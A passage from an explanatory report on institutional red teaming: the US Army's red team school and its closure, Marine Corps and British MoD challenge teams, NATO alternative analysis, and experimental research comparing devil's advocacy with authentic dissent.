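The Army puts the skill code on an officer's personnel record and attaches the same codes to posts, so a headquarters with a post coded 7J can ask for someone who has taken the course. This made graduates easier to find but gave them no right to see a commander or a draft plan.

Hoffman's class in 2015 had about a dozen students. If that was typical, the ten courses a year that awarded a code produced roughly 120 graduates annually, in an army with tens of thousands of officers. That could staff many red teams, but it was far too few to change the Army's culture as the Board had hoped, unless graduates passed the methods on. The school also sent instructors to teach elsewhere up to seven times a year.

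Leader students read Clausewitz alongside the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, studied non-Western military theory and spent a week on a practical problem. UFMCS later organised its teaching under four principles:

- **Critical thinking** meant taking arguments apart and testing their assumptions and analogies.
- **Cultural empathy** meant working out how a situation looked to adversaries, allies and local people.
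- **Self-awareness** meant learning how one's own experience and temperament shape decisions. Students kept a daily journal and told the class their life stories in an exercise called "Who Am I?".
- **Groupthink mitigation** meant getting honest views from people who would otherwise keep quiet.

The Army's public description of the school emphasized culture. According to the U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014), the school's mandate was to help students escape "the influence of Western military thought". Cultural study was the easier part of the curriculum to advertise because an officer can study how Afghan villagers see a patrol without telling a general that the plan is wrong. The emphasis on culture also tied the school's reputation to wars that the Army was about to leave.

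### Two methods from the handbook

The school's *Red Team Handbook* contains nearly 50 tools, many borrowed from business books and intelligence manuals. One of the quickest is the premortem, which comes from Klein's work. UFMCS recommends it just before a staff wargames its courses of action. A staff could use it, for example, on the earlier plan that relies on four days' warning for the reservists.

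1. Everyone reads the plan.
2. The facilitator tells the group to accept that the plan has failed, and asks what caused the failure.
3. Each person spends several minutes alone, writing down every cause they can think of. One officer writes that the warning came only twelve hours before the attack, and another that the railway could not move the reservists in time.
4. The facilitator goes round the room, taking one cause at a time from each person and writing it on a board until nobody has any left. Nobody may comment on an idea, and the ban covers nods, groans and rolled eyes.
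5. The group goes back to the plan and gives each cause an owner, who works out how to change the plan.
6. The staff keeps the list and rereads it as the plan develops.

A premortem makes doubting the four days part of the exercise, whereas in an ordinary meeting an officer who did so would be criticising the boss's plan. Writing alone also stops the first speaker from setting everyone else's agenda. But going round the room reveals who thought of what, and the person responsible for a problem may be the planner who created it. The procedure also doesn't include taking the list to the commander.

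When people are afraid to speak, a facilitator can ask the most junior person to speak first, or can use anonymous written input:

1. The facilitator asks a question, such as "Which assumption in this plan worries you most?", and everyone writes an answer before any discussion.
2. The facilitator collects the answers and shares them without names.
3. The group discusses each idea on its merits.
4. If there are too many ideas, the group votes. In the handbook's example, five people produce 21 different ideas. Each person has five votes and can give at most two of them to one idea, and the group then concentrates on the three favourites.

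Anonymity protects a junior officer who raises an awkward fact, but the group can still vote it down. If only one of the five has checked the railway timetable and found a problem, that person can give it only two of the group's 25 votes, and any idea that three colleagues mildly like will beat it. A careful facilitator would have someone check factual claims before the vote. Anonymity is also weaker in a small staff, where colleagues know who used to work in transport and can often guess who raised the point.

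### Graduates in headquarters

TRADOC planned a team of three to five officers for every division, corps and army headquarters, starting in fiscal year 2009. At corps level the leader would be a colonel, who could deal with the heads of the main staff sections as an equal. Most members would be majors with a background in strategy, intelligence or a foreign region. The team would work for the commander or for the chief of staff, who runs the headquarters from day to day. The 4th Infantry Division did not wait for the new posts, and its leaders decided to form a three-officer team less than two months after returning from Baghdad, according to *Risking Critique* in Armed Forces Journal.

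In practice, many teams ended up under the intelligence staff. An earlier edition of the handbook, reproduced by OODA Loop, lists red teams in the intelligence centres of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world. The Joint Chiefs called for separation in 2016, but Lex Oren still finds most red teams inside intelligence sections in 2026, where they have easy access but limited independence, like the CIA's Red Cell.

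Such a team can avoid trouble by writing only about the enemy. Armed Forces Journal's *A Better Way to Use Red Teams* sketches a team for an "Arctic Command" whose two analysts, borrowed from the intelligence staff, explore how an adversary sees events and try not to contradict the regular estimates. *Don't Box in the Red Team*, in the same journal, argues that a red team should also review its own organisation, because one that only describes foreign environments will have less to add as ordinary analysts and planners learn to do this themselves.

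The most detailed comparison of placements is a master's thesis by a Marine major, Ronald Rega's *MEF and MEB Red Teams* (2013). Rega had spent three years on red teams. The thesis covers five arrangements, four of which had already operated:

| Team | Worked for | Full-time members | Independence | Contact with other staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing, Iraq, 2004–05 | Commanding general | 15 | High | Moderate |
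| Regional Command (South West), Afghanistan, 2011–12 | Plans officer, then assessment officer | 5 | Low | High |
| 2nd Marine Aircraft Wing (Forward), Afghanistan, 2011 | Chief of staff | 2 | Moderate | Moderate |
| International force headquarters, Afghanistan, 2010–12 | Intelligence chief | 5 to 10 | Low | Low |

The first team briefed Major General James Amos every day. Rega considers this the most effective arrangement, but warns that it depends on the commander's backing.

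The red team sent to south-western Afghanistan first met the headquarters staff barely two months before deployment. The staff saw the team as a threat and marginalised it. Its members won acceptance by sitting in planning meetings every day, where they could raise objections before anyone had put the plan on slides and grown attached to it. But they worked three levels below the commanding general, and had to persuade several layers of officers before the general would hear their doubts about the command's basic assumptions.

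The team at the international headquarters consisted of US Army officers and civilians. It showed its papers only to selected readers and never learned how those readers used them. Its members judged their success by whether they heard other officers repeat their ideas and phrases. This is weak evidence, because a phrase can spread through a headquarters without changing a decision.

A chief of staff could also divert a red team to other work. Rega warns that such a team can turn into a "special initiatives group". The two members of the 2nd Wing's team studied how to handle support requests faster and make better use of surveillance aircraft. This efficiency consulting was useful, but neither of them was testing whether the wing's plans made sense.

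A red team's placement also affects its members' careers. An officer's immediate supervisor normally writes the officer's evaluation, so red teamers in a plans section were probably evaluated by the head of the section they were criticising. Amos's team had less reason to worry about offending the planners, but more reason to worry about offending Amos.

Rega argues that a red team's effectiveness depends on more than access to the commander. The four cases support this only weakly, because the only team with high independence was also the only one that worked directly for a commander. It was also by far the largest, so its success could have come from its size. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, and Rega rated them all after serving on one of the teams.

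Most other accounts also come from people with a stake in the answer. TRADOC concedes that the value of a three- to five-person team is hard to quantify, and relies on praise from graduates and commanders. Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) draws on interviews and covers far more organisations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Friendly Fire* (2015) describes the book as offering numerous anecdotes from the military, intelligence and business, and advice on best practice. Interviews with red teamers are a good way to learn how such teams fail, because members know who ignored them, but like the published Israeli cases, they can't show how often the teams' challenges were right.

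### The Marine Corps's version

Amos later became commandant of the Marine Corps. In 2010 he ordered a red team for each Marine Expeditionary Force, the Corps's largest formation, and for each brigade that deployed. His guidance listed the teams' tasks but did not specify their place in the headquarters, and it caused confusion by calling them "red cells". In 2013 a letter explaining their mission was still an unsigned draft, and Rega predicted that without doctrine and standards, red teaming in the Corps was "doomed to fail".

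The Corps did write some doctrine. Lex Oren counts 61 mentions of red teaming in its planning manual, compared with 10 in the Army's, which runs to more than 400 pages. But according to Hoffman, the Corps closed its red team school at Quantico, Virginia, a couple of years before the Army closed its own. CIMSEC's *Intel Owns Red* refers to the commandant's red team in the past tense. Rega was right that the teams needed doctrine, but doctrine alone was evidently not enough.

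A book reviewer for War on the Rocks doubted the value of training specialists. The Marine Corps was teaching about 20 Marines to be professional critics, while roughly 400 future commanders and planners went through its schools each year, and the reviewer asked why it didn't teach the 400 instead. Commanders with a red team might also leave the hard thinking about their options to the team. That is a fair worry, but planners who know how to test an assumption still have deadlines to meet and superiors to please. Red teamers don't have to produce the plan, so they have more time to test its assumptions and less reason to avoid doing so.

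### The closure and the Army's reasons

In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, sent Hoffman a statement saying that the Army would withdraw the school's $2.5 million in funding on 1 October 2021 and spend it on "other priorities". French objected that the Army and the rest of the Defense Department would lose the ability to train red teamers, and wrote that the school's leaders had "exhausted the avenues for reconsideration".

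The statement gives no fuller reason, but the Army's other decisions that month suggest one. Coffee or Die Magazine reported that the Army was also shutting its Asymmetric Warfare Group and Rapid Equipping Force, both products of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, to prepare for threats from Russia and China. The Army had presented the red team school as a source of cultural understanding, so it probably looked like part of the same era. Steven Bucci, a former Special Forces officer at the Heritage Foundation, called the school's closure "shortsighted" and compared it with the Army's turn away from counterinsurgency after Vietnam.

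Hoffman blamed President Donald Trump for the closure, citing his diversion of Pentagon money to a border wall and his dislike of analysis that contradicted him. The article contains no evidence that either led to this cut. Hoffman had a commercial interest, since his firm teaches red teaming to companies and military commands, though the closure removed a competitor.

The Army did not save much. That same month the Pentagon awarded $20 million a year, eight times the school's budget, to a university consortium on hypersonic weapons. Low cost may help to keep Israel's Review Department open, but it did not protect the school. Unlike the department, the school was little known outside the military, and its graduates were mostly mid-ranking officers spread across many headquarters.

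### What remains in 2026

Gerber writes that the school closed in 2021 without a designated successor, and that red team education is now split among the services' schools and online modules. Many commands kept people to play the enemy but gave up the standing teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. Lex Oren reports that red team instruction continues for some cyber operations and in Special Operations Command, but that conventional Army officers do not receive it in their professional education. He also describes the Navy Red Enterprise, a new naval intelligence programme meant to expand red teaming in the fleet. The handbook is still available on an Army garrison's website.

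The Army still has posts for red teamers. A search of its personnel tables on 5 September 2024 found 235 positions coded 7J across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. No school now awards the code, so the number of qualified officers shrinks as graduates retire. A major who took the course in 2012 has probably become a colonel or left the service.

Lex Oren wants the Army to reopen the school, attach the code to important planning and operations posts, and put trained red teamers in every headquarters down to the battalion, a unit of about 600 soldiers. Some of his evidence is weak. Two of his examples, the Allied deception before the Normandy landings in 1944 and the invasion of Panama in 1989, succeeded long before the school existed, which suggests that good staffs can understand an enemy without it.

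Gerber would give every planner some training in testing assumptions, perhaps only two hours for beginners, and reserve permanent red teams for headquarters that plan continuously for major wars, such as European Command and Indo-Pacific Command. This seems a better use of scarce specialists, because a battalion often has to plan in hours and has few people to spare. Two hours is enough to teach a junior planner what a premortem is, but running one in front of a sceptical colonel would take much more training.

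Neither kind of training changes what happens after someone finds a bad assumption. Gerber's team at Central Command found two such assumptions, but the plans did not change. The Navy's submarine reviewers, by contrast, answered directly to an official who could act on their findings, and their programme had lasted about thirty years when the Defense Science Board examined it. If the Army reopened the school and changed nothing else, a new graduate could still end up working in a plans section for the officer whose plan most needed criticism. Moving the red team directly under the commander and having someone outside the planning staff write its members' evaluations would cost much less than $2.5 million a year.

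## Red teaming in the British Ministry of Defence and NATO

### The red team of February 2003

Less than a month before the invasion of Iraq, the British Ministry of Defence formed a small red team within its Defence Intelligence Staff. The team was to give planners an independent view of the intelligence, challenging its assumptions and main judgments where necessary and pointing out where more work was needed. Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry describes the episode in *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003*. In its first report, the team stressed that coalition troops would have to prevent a security vacuum. It warned that Iraqi support could fade quickly without an acceptable interim administration and a clear path to Iraqi rule, and that al-Qaeda might find favourable conditions in the country.

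All three dangers became real within about a year. The team's papers went to the Chiefs of Staff, the military's operational headquarters, the Foreign Office, the Iraq Planning Unit and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which wrote the government's main assessments. The Inquiry found no evidence that anyone in the prime minister's office saw them. Martin Howard, the senior civilian in the Defence Intelligence Staff, told the Inquiry the team had raised "some interesting points", but he did not recall it having a huge impact on the staff's work. *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, mid-2001 to January 2003* quotes his view that the team's practical effect would have been on analysts rather than on policy.

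The team started too late for its main warning to be of much use. Preventing a security vacuum takes police, engineers and administrators, and nobody can find them in three or four weeks. Planners who read the same warning in September 2002 would have had time to act on it, even if Howard was right to doubt that his staff could have produced fundamentally better intelligence with a few more months.

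### What the Chilcot report led to

Chilcot's report, published in July 2016, criticised Tony Blair, the prime minister in 2003, for sidelining his cabinet and relying on a close-knit group of advisers (Foster, 2016, *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*). It also found that the main departments had failed to share information or to weigh the risks of an invasion adequately. That November Chilcot told a parliamentary committee that top civil servants should question ministers more readily, even when doing so took courage. In 2017 Sir Mark Lyall Grant, the national security adviser, wrote a detailed assessment of the lessons. The British Academy's *How the Iraq War led to a legacy of public mistrust* describes the assessment's "Chilcot checklist" of ways to improve policy-making.

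The Ministry of Defence has used the Iraq Inquiry to justify both its current handbook and its permanent challenge office. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lists four of the Inquiry's findings: the case for war was deficient, certainty about Iraq's weapons was unjustified, peaceful alternatives had not been tried, and planning was wholly inadequate. It argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis and a better outcome.

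This is plausible for the weapons assessments, where challenging the analysts in 2002 might have lowered their confidence. It is much less convincing for planning for the aftermath, because the Ministry had a red team studying that. The team identified the main dangers, but its warnings made little difference. Chilcot's appeal for courage among senior officials fits that case better than new techniques do, since somebody still had to take the warnings to Downing Street.

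### From red teams to a "red team mindset"

The Ministry of Defence published its first guide to red teaming in February 2010 and a second edition in January 2013. The 2013 guide dealt with independent red teams as an aid to decision-makers. In the third edition, published in June 2021, the Ministry moved the emphasis to what it calls a red team mindset, in which individuals and teams routinely use quick challenge techniques on their own work. The Ministry's *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021) confirms that the new edition still covers formal teams, though they are no longer the central theme. The Ministry made this change because formal teams take time to assemble, overstretched organisations often can't spare the people, and events may move too fast for such teams.

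Guidance of this kind is evidence of what an institution wants its staff to do, and perhaps of what has gone wrong before, but it is a poor guide to what they do in practice. The UK Ministry of Defence writes that red teaming became more widely used in Britain over the decade to 2021, but gives no figures.

It defines red teaming as "the independent application of a range of structured, creative and critical thinking techniques", with the aim of helping someone reach a better-informed decision or improve a product. The handbook then divides the techniques into two sets:

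| | Red team mindset | Deliberate red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Anyone, including the planners | Preferably a separate team |
| Time needed | Short enough for urgent work | Up to several hours for each technique |
| Suitable problems | Everyday or urgent | Complex, with time to think |
| Examples | Assumption check, devil's advocacy, "everyone speaks once" | Analysis of competing hypotheses, cone of plausibility |

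In analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst compares several explanations with the same evidence and looks for evidence against each. To build a cone of plausibility, an analyst identifies the main forces behind a situation and works out several futures by changing the assumptions about them. For the defence plan that relies on four days' warning, a planner with twenty minutes could ask what would happen if the warning were twelve hours. A separate team with a day could also check whether the intelligence supports four days.

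In the quick form of devil's advocacy, one person argues that an existing plan will fail and gives the reasons. The Ministry prefers a team member who had little part in writing the plan, and it suggests rotating the job. Rotation protects people's careers, because nobody becomes the permanent critic, and a colleague who is usually supportive may get a better hearing than an official contrarian. But a person who does the job twice a year won't become very good at it. For close-knit teams, the Ministry says a devil's advocate from outside is better still. It also advises leaders not to reveal their preferences early and to stay away from some meetings.

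The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that if colleagues treat the exercise as a formality, they may miss the advocate's points and become more confident in a bad plan because it has apparently passed a test. A token challenge can therefore be worse than none. For example, a commander who knows that nobody has examined the four-day assumption may keep some troops in reserve, but may not do so after seeing a slide headed "assumptions tested".

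### NATO's alternative analysis

NATO calls its version of red teaming alternative analysis. Americans use the same term for testing intelligence judgments, but NATO applies it to decisions in general, defining it as "the deliberate application of independent, critical thought and alternative perspective" to improve them. NATO published the second edition of its handbook on the subject in 2017. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO's approach draws largely on the British guide of 2013.

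The Ministry's and NATO's approaches have since diverged. NATO took its approach from a British guide about independent teams, but four years after NATO's second edition the Ministry shifted its emphasis to individual habits, a mindset it presents as a further refinement of red teaming. A British officer who joins a NATO headquarters may therefore share most of the staff's vocabulary but expect something different when somebody proposes a red team exercise. Both definitions contain the word "independent", which fits a separate team well but is hard to apply to planners checking their own plan.

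### The sponsor and the team leader

The Ministry still considers external red teams very effective, and the 2021 handbook explains how to set one up. The team needs a sponsor, usually a senior person who wants a decision or plan tested. The sponsor writes what the Ministry calls the "exam question", sets the scope and, where necessary, provides the authority for the work. The sponsor should also be ready to accept the findings and act on them.

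This gives the team a powerful customer but limits its independence. Israel's Review Department is supposed to choose its own subjects, whereas a British team of this kind answers the question it receives. If the sponsor asks whether the railway can move the reservists in four days, the team may analyse the railway well without questioning the four-day figure. A good team leader would notice this and go back to the sponsor to propose a better question, since the leader's duties include advising the sponsor on how best to use the team.

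The leader also chooses the members and techniques, checks the quality of the work and usually delivers the result. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook makes the leader responsible for ensuring that the team gets the information it needs, but the handbook is advice and can't oblige another branch to hand over its files. In practice, the sponsor's rank probably determines how much the team sees.

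The Ministry recommends that a red team have four to eight members, ideally six. Smaller teams lack variety, and in larger ones people contribute less and discussion is harder to manage. It also recommends mixing experts on the subject with intelligent outsiders who know nothing about it. This mixture would have satisfied both sides of a 1974 argument at the CIA, where Richard Shryock wanted a challenger from outside the analysts' consensus and the managers thought only specialists could do the job.

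A British red team of six would have three times the staff that the Review Department had in October 2023, but it would disband afterwards. The Ministry says that a red team should ideally form for a particular project rather than be permanent. A temporary team can have the right experts each time, and its members return to their old jobs before they have antagonised too many people. But it has no institutional memory, so its members will not know whether a different team questioned the same assumption two years earlier, or what became of the objection.

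Whether the team reports in writing or in person, both the sponsor and the planners will probably see its findings. The Ministry asks for conclusions that are fair, justified, constructive and not personal, and it tells teams not to avoid hard truths. This advice is sensible, but almost all of it is addressed to the team. The sponsor must be "prepared to accept and act on" the findings, which in one way is too much to ask, since the team may be wrong. The written reply that Gerber wants from American planners would be easier to require and check, and it would leave a record for the next team.

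### What a habit can replace

Teaching everyone to question assumptions costs little, works on plans too small or urgent for a red team, and lets people catch a mistake before anyone has become attached to it. The planners also know the subject and already have the documents.

Red teaming is less independent when it is a staff habit rather than the job of a separate team. The UK Ministry of Defence admits that arguing against one's own plan takes "tricky mental gymnastics", so it prefers to have a colleague do it. But a colleague from the same office has read the same intelligence and has the same boss. A habit also has no sponsor, report or deadline. If a staff stops questioning its assumptions during a busy month, nobody will notice, whereas a cancelled red team exercise at least shows up in the calendar.

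An example with invented numbers shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a headquarters writes 100 plans a year, and 20 of them rest on a seriously mistaken assumption. In 15 of these, one planner made the mistake, for example by using an out-of-date railway timetable. In the other 5, everyone in the headquarters believes the mistaken assumption, such as the four days' warning.

If every planner uses the quick techniques and they catch a fifth of the slips, the headquarters corrects 3 plans. It corrects almost none of the 5 shared mistakes, because the colleague who plays devil's advocate shares the mistaken belief. If a red team has time to read only 10 plans, picked at random, an average of 2 will contain a mistake. If the team finds 60 per cent of the mistakes in the plans it reads, it will find 1.2 on average, fewer than the 3 corrected with the quick techniques.

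The result changes if the team concentrates on plans that nobody disputes. If 4 of the 5 shared mistakes are in the 10 plans it reads, it will find 2.4 of them on average, while the habit would have found hardly any. A headquarters with both could leave the timetables to the planners and send the red team the assumptions everyone agrees on. The Ministry's handbook includes both methods but sorts problems mainly by complexity and the time available. The level of agreement would be a useful third test, and General Graham suggested something like it to the American agencies in 1974.

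### How far the handbook has travelled

The public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 published the UK Ministry of Defence's red teaming handbook among its evidence. That edition came out in June 2021, more than a year after the first lockdown, so it can't have influenced early decisions in the pandemic. Officials could have used the 2013 guide in early 2020, but the inquiry's publication of the later edition doesn't show that they did.

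On 8 April 2026 the UK Resilience Academy, which trains people to prepare for emergencies, issued a notice recommending the UK Ministry of Defence handbook to civilian as well as military readers. The 2021 edition was then almost five years old and still in circulation. The notice describes red teaming as an activity for both individuals and teams, in line with the Ministry's shift of emphasis. Neither the notice nor that shift shows whether civil servants who download the handbook go on to question plans.

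### The Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge

In January 2022, seven months after advising readers to prefer temporary teams, the Ministry of Defence opened a permanent office for net assessment, which means comparing one's own long-term strengths and weaknesses with those of rivals. Gavin Williamson, then defence secretary, had announced plans for the office in December 2018, soon after the think tank Policy Exchange argued for one. In an early written answer to Parliament, the Ministry added red teaming and developing doctrine to the proposed office's tasks, but it had not yet decided the office's size or budget. Policy Exchange's *The MoD's newly independent 'net assessment' capability can make a huge difference* (2022) welcomed the office's direct line to the defence secretary.

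Rob Johnson, an Oxford historian of war and former soldier, became the office's first director that May. The Ministry of Defence's *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State's Office* called the office the "main bulwark of critical thinking" in the Ministry. It had about 25 staff and was to advise the defence secretary and the Defence Board, the Ministry's top committee. It was also to take over a directorate that had given ministers independent assessments of British combat power since 1995.

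The permanent staff share the work of challenging plans with experts they bring in from inside and outside government for each project. Israel's two reviewers had no such pool of experts. This arrangement makes the standing office fit the handbook better than it first appears to, because the core staff can remember past exercises and maintain relationships with the planners, while the temporary members bring knowledge and a fresh view.

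By November 2023 the office had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years, about one every three weeks, and dozens of informal ones, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). That period began in spring 2021, so the count must include exercises from before the office formally opened. The office had formed rapid red teams to help with decisions on topics such as Ukraine. It also invited people across the Ministry and the armed forces to write "challenge papers", a route for authentic dissent that resembles Aman's "Another Opinion" procedure. It jointly funded a training pack with the Foreign Office and met other departments that do similar work every quarter.

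These measures show an impressive amount of activity for a small staff, but not how many plans changed. Modern Civil Service acknowledges that challenge "is not always successful", but gives no example of a success or a failure.

### What the first director said in office and afterwards

In October 2022 Johnson explained the office's method to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee. Its analysts compared Britain with possible enemies in military power, political and social cohesion, diplomatic isolation, economic strength, resilience, science and the ability to understand events. They looked well ahead, because an analyst who studies only today's threats will project the present into the future. The committee's *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022) records him as saying that they had assessed the nature of the Russian threat accurately, but that President Putin's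 decision to go to war had surprised them. Similarly, in 1973 Israel's Aman knew what forces Egypt had at the canal but misjudged whether it would use them.

Johnson told the Lords that a check that summer had found the government's 2021 defence and foreign policy review sound overall and its policies broadly correct. Critics called the review a gamble because it relied more on advanced technology than on large forces. Johnson argued that a focus on technology could itself produce mass, in the form of cheap drones.

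By May 2025 he had left the Ministry, and he told the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain had neither the mass nor the munitions to defend its allies. He thought the navy could get two destroyers to sea. He could find no comparable weakness in British history since the 1790s. The transcript is in Beyond the Vote's *The UK contribution to European Security* (2025).

Johnson may have changed his mind as the war in Ukraine went on, and the two committees asked him different questions. But serving officials who appear before Parliament normally explain the government's policy, whatever they tell ministers in private, so public statements by the head of such an office are a poor guide to how strongly it challenges policy. Johnson said his civil service colleagues would remember him as "a fierce critical friend".

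Fred Thomas, a Labour MP on the committee, pointed out that the failings Johnson described dated from the years when Johnson's job was to challenge the defence secretary, and asked whether the minister had not listened. Johnson replied that he had been only one person with a small, dedicated team, and that it was "not for want of trying". He mostly blamed the dealings between defence secretaries, the Treasury and the prime minister's office, in which defence had often lost arguments over money since 1990.

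He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits what happened in 2003. The challengers then also reached senior people in their own ministry, but the decisions that mattered were made elsewhere. The office could persuade a defence secretary that the country had too few ships, but the secretary still needed Treasury money to build more.

The same limit affected a wargame on home defence. The Ministry simulated an armed attack on Britain and invited other government agencies and local officials. Johnson recalled that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of departments, was "less than enthusiastic" because it regarded the subject as its own. At the end, its officials said they would have a plan by November 2024. Johnson later noticed a web page telling the public what to do in an emergency, and remarked that an attack would probably cut off the electricity people needed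 to read it. This is one man's account of a rival department, but the web page is the nearest thing to a visible result from any of the known exercises.

The office also had trouble with the Ministry's procurement process. Two small companies told Johnson that their AI tools would let him manage with fewer staff, but he says both went out of business while the process kept restarting.

### The changes of 2025

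Johnson left when the general election was called in May 2024. Labour won it, and in July 2025 the new defence secretary, John Healey, announced the post of strategic adviser and head of review and challenge, "to keep us all up to the mark, including me", as Beyond the Vote quotes him. Malcolm Chalmers, deputy head of the defence think tank RUSI, took up the post in August. An MP had asked whether Healey meant to abolish the challenge office. Luke Pollard (2025) replied in *Ministry of Defence*, a written answer to Parliament, that there were no plans to do so and that the office's roughly thirty staff would go on running red teams and wargames.

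The office therefore survived a change of government with slightly more people than it had in 2022. The US Army's school and several of the American offices did not manage this when resources were tight. But the British office's leadership is now split between two people. Pollard explained that Chalmers has many of the director's responsibilities but is not a direct replacement. Chalmers oversees the office and gives it tasks, while a civil servant with the rank of deputy director runs it from day to day. In Israel, by contrast, Aman's reform raises the rank of the Review Department's permanent head.

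One advantage of the arrangement is that Chalmers does not manage the staff, so he can spend his time advising the defence secretary and, when needed, the Ministry's top civil servant and the head of the armed forces. He came from outside the Ministry and has written about defence budgets, the subject on which Johnson thought the Ministry kept losing. According to RUSI's *Malcolm Chalmers*, he advised two Labour foreign secretaries, Jack Straw and Margaret Beckett. That may make a Labour minister more willing to listen to him, though a minister from another party might want somebody else.

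Chalmers's duties are more of a problem. Pollard told Parliament that Chalmers would challenge the Defence Board, reform the way the Ministry questions its policies, advise on making its strategy coherent, work closely with the staff who write it, and help with strategic communications when required. These duties will give him early access to drafts, which outside reviewers rarely get, but they also make him partly responsible for the strategy. If the Ministry adopts a strategy he helped to shape, the office that should test it will take its tasks from him.

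## What experiments show about assigned dissent

Experimenters can compare decisions made with and without a critic by giving many small groups the same problem and assigning a critic to only some of them. The histories of these offices don't allow that comparison, because they can't show how the same decision would have turned out without a critic. Most of the experiments come from business schools and psychology departments, but a few tested working intelligence analysts.

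### Devil's advocacy against consensus

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan ran one of the best-known comparisons, in which small groups of MBA students worked on a business case. Some groups used consensus, talking until everyone could accept a recommendation. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote a plan and listed its assumptions, and the other half criticised it until the planners produced a version everyone could accept. Other groups used dialectical inquiry, in which the critics respond with a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. For example, if a defence plan assumes four days' warning, a devil's advocate challenges that assumption, while a dialectical critic writes a plan that assumes twelve hours.

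Both forms of conflict led to better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy.

One reason may be that argument makes better use of group members' abilities. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict method did significantly better than their own average member, and they made better use of their members' abilities than consensus groups did. The conflict methods again produced better decisions in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989), which studied fast-rising middle managers rather than students, and over a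 longer period.

It is less clear which form of conflict works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and got the reverse of the 1986 result. Devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, though those groups took longer to finish their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus. A review office probably shouldn't choose between the two methods on this evidence. The effort each requires is a better guide, since criticising a plan takes much less work than writing another one.

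Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory studies in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Some of the early work was shaky. Much of it asked people to learn to predict an outcome from several clues, which is very different from planning a campaign, and Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants saw the material affected the results.

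De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams that disagreed more about their task tended to perform worse. This may be compatible with the more encouraging laboratory results. The studies it covers mostly measured disagreement instead of creating it, and failing teams argue more, so the disagreement could be a symptom of poor performance. The laboratory methods also keep conflict within limits, because everyone knows whose turn it is to criticise and the exercise ends with an agreed plan.

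### Better decisions and less satisfied members

A method can improve a group's decisions while lowering its members' satisfaction, or the reverse. In the 1986 experiment, the consensus groups made worse decisions on average, but their members were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the group's decision.

Students can tolerate an unpleasant hour, but a standing office needs its colleagues' cooperation for years and can lose access if they resent it. The American managers who opposed a permanent challenger in 1974 may have been protecting their territory, but the experiments suggest they were right to expect some discomfort.

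Assigned dissent doesn't always cause discomfort. In *The Boundaries Extended*, participants were more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus or devil's advocacy. The setting may also matter. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) found that groups working through computers were more satisfied with the process than groups meeting face to face, but no more satisfied with the decision. If people find criticism easier to take on a screen than in person, this mildly supports written challenges, such as the anonymous notes that the US Army's school taught.

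### Role-players and real dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people could produce the useful effects of dissent by pretending to disagree. Nemeth was interested in how a dissenter changes other people's thinking, even when the dissenter is wrong and persuades nobody. In two experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared people who seemed to hold a minority view with people who were only role-playing it. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's account of both experiments.

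In one experiment, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose from eight bands, each $75,000 wide except the open-ended top one, and everyone started below $150,000. The four sat at a partitioned table and communicated by computer, but the messages each participant read were written in advance by the researchers. Some participants saw the other three agree with them. Others saw one of the three argue for much higher compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases.

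Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original position. This result gives some experimental support to the UK Ministry of Defence's warning that a token challenge can make a staff more confident in a bad plan.

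Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a better devil's advocate could work as well as a sincere dissenter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the researchers' accomplice typed the same prepared comments in every version. In one version the accomplice appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three the accomplice was a devil's advocate, and participants either did not know the accomplice's private opinion, knew it matched the majority's, or knew it matched the position being argued. Participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

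Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates did not differ from one another on any measure, and there was no benefit even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the argument. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because there is no point in trying to change that person's mind.

In the experiments, the "authentic" dissenter was as scripted as the devil's advocate, and only the participants' beliefs about the dissenter differed. Sincere dissent from a real office may therefore have little effect if readers assume that the job requires an objection. Kuperwasser explained the Review Department's loss of influence in this way.

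### Did the result hold up?

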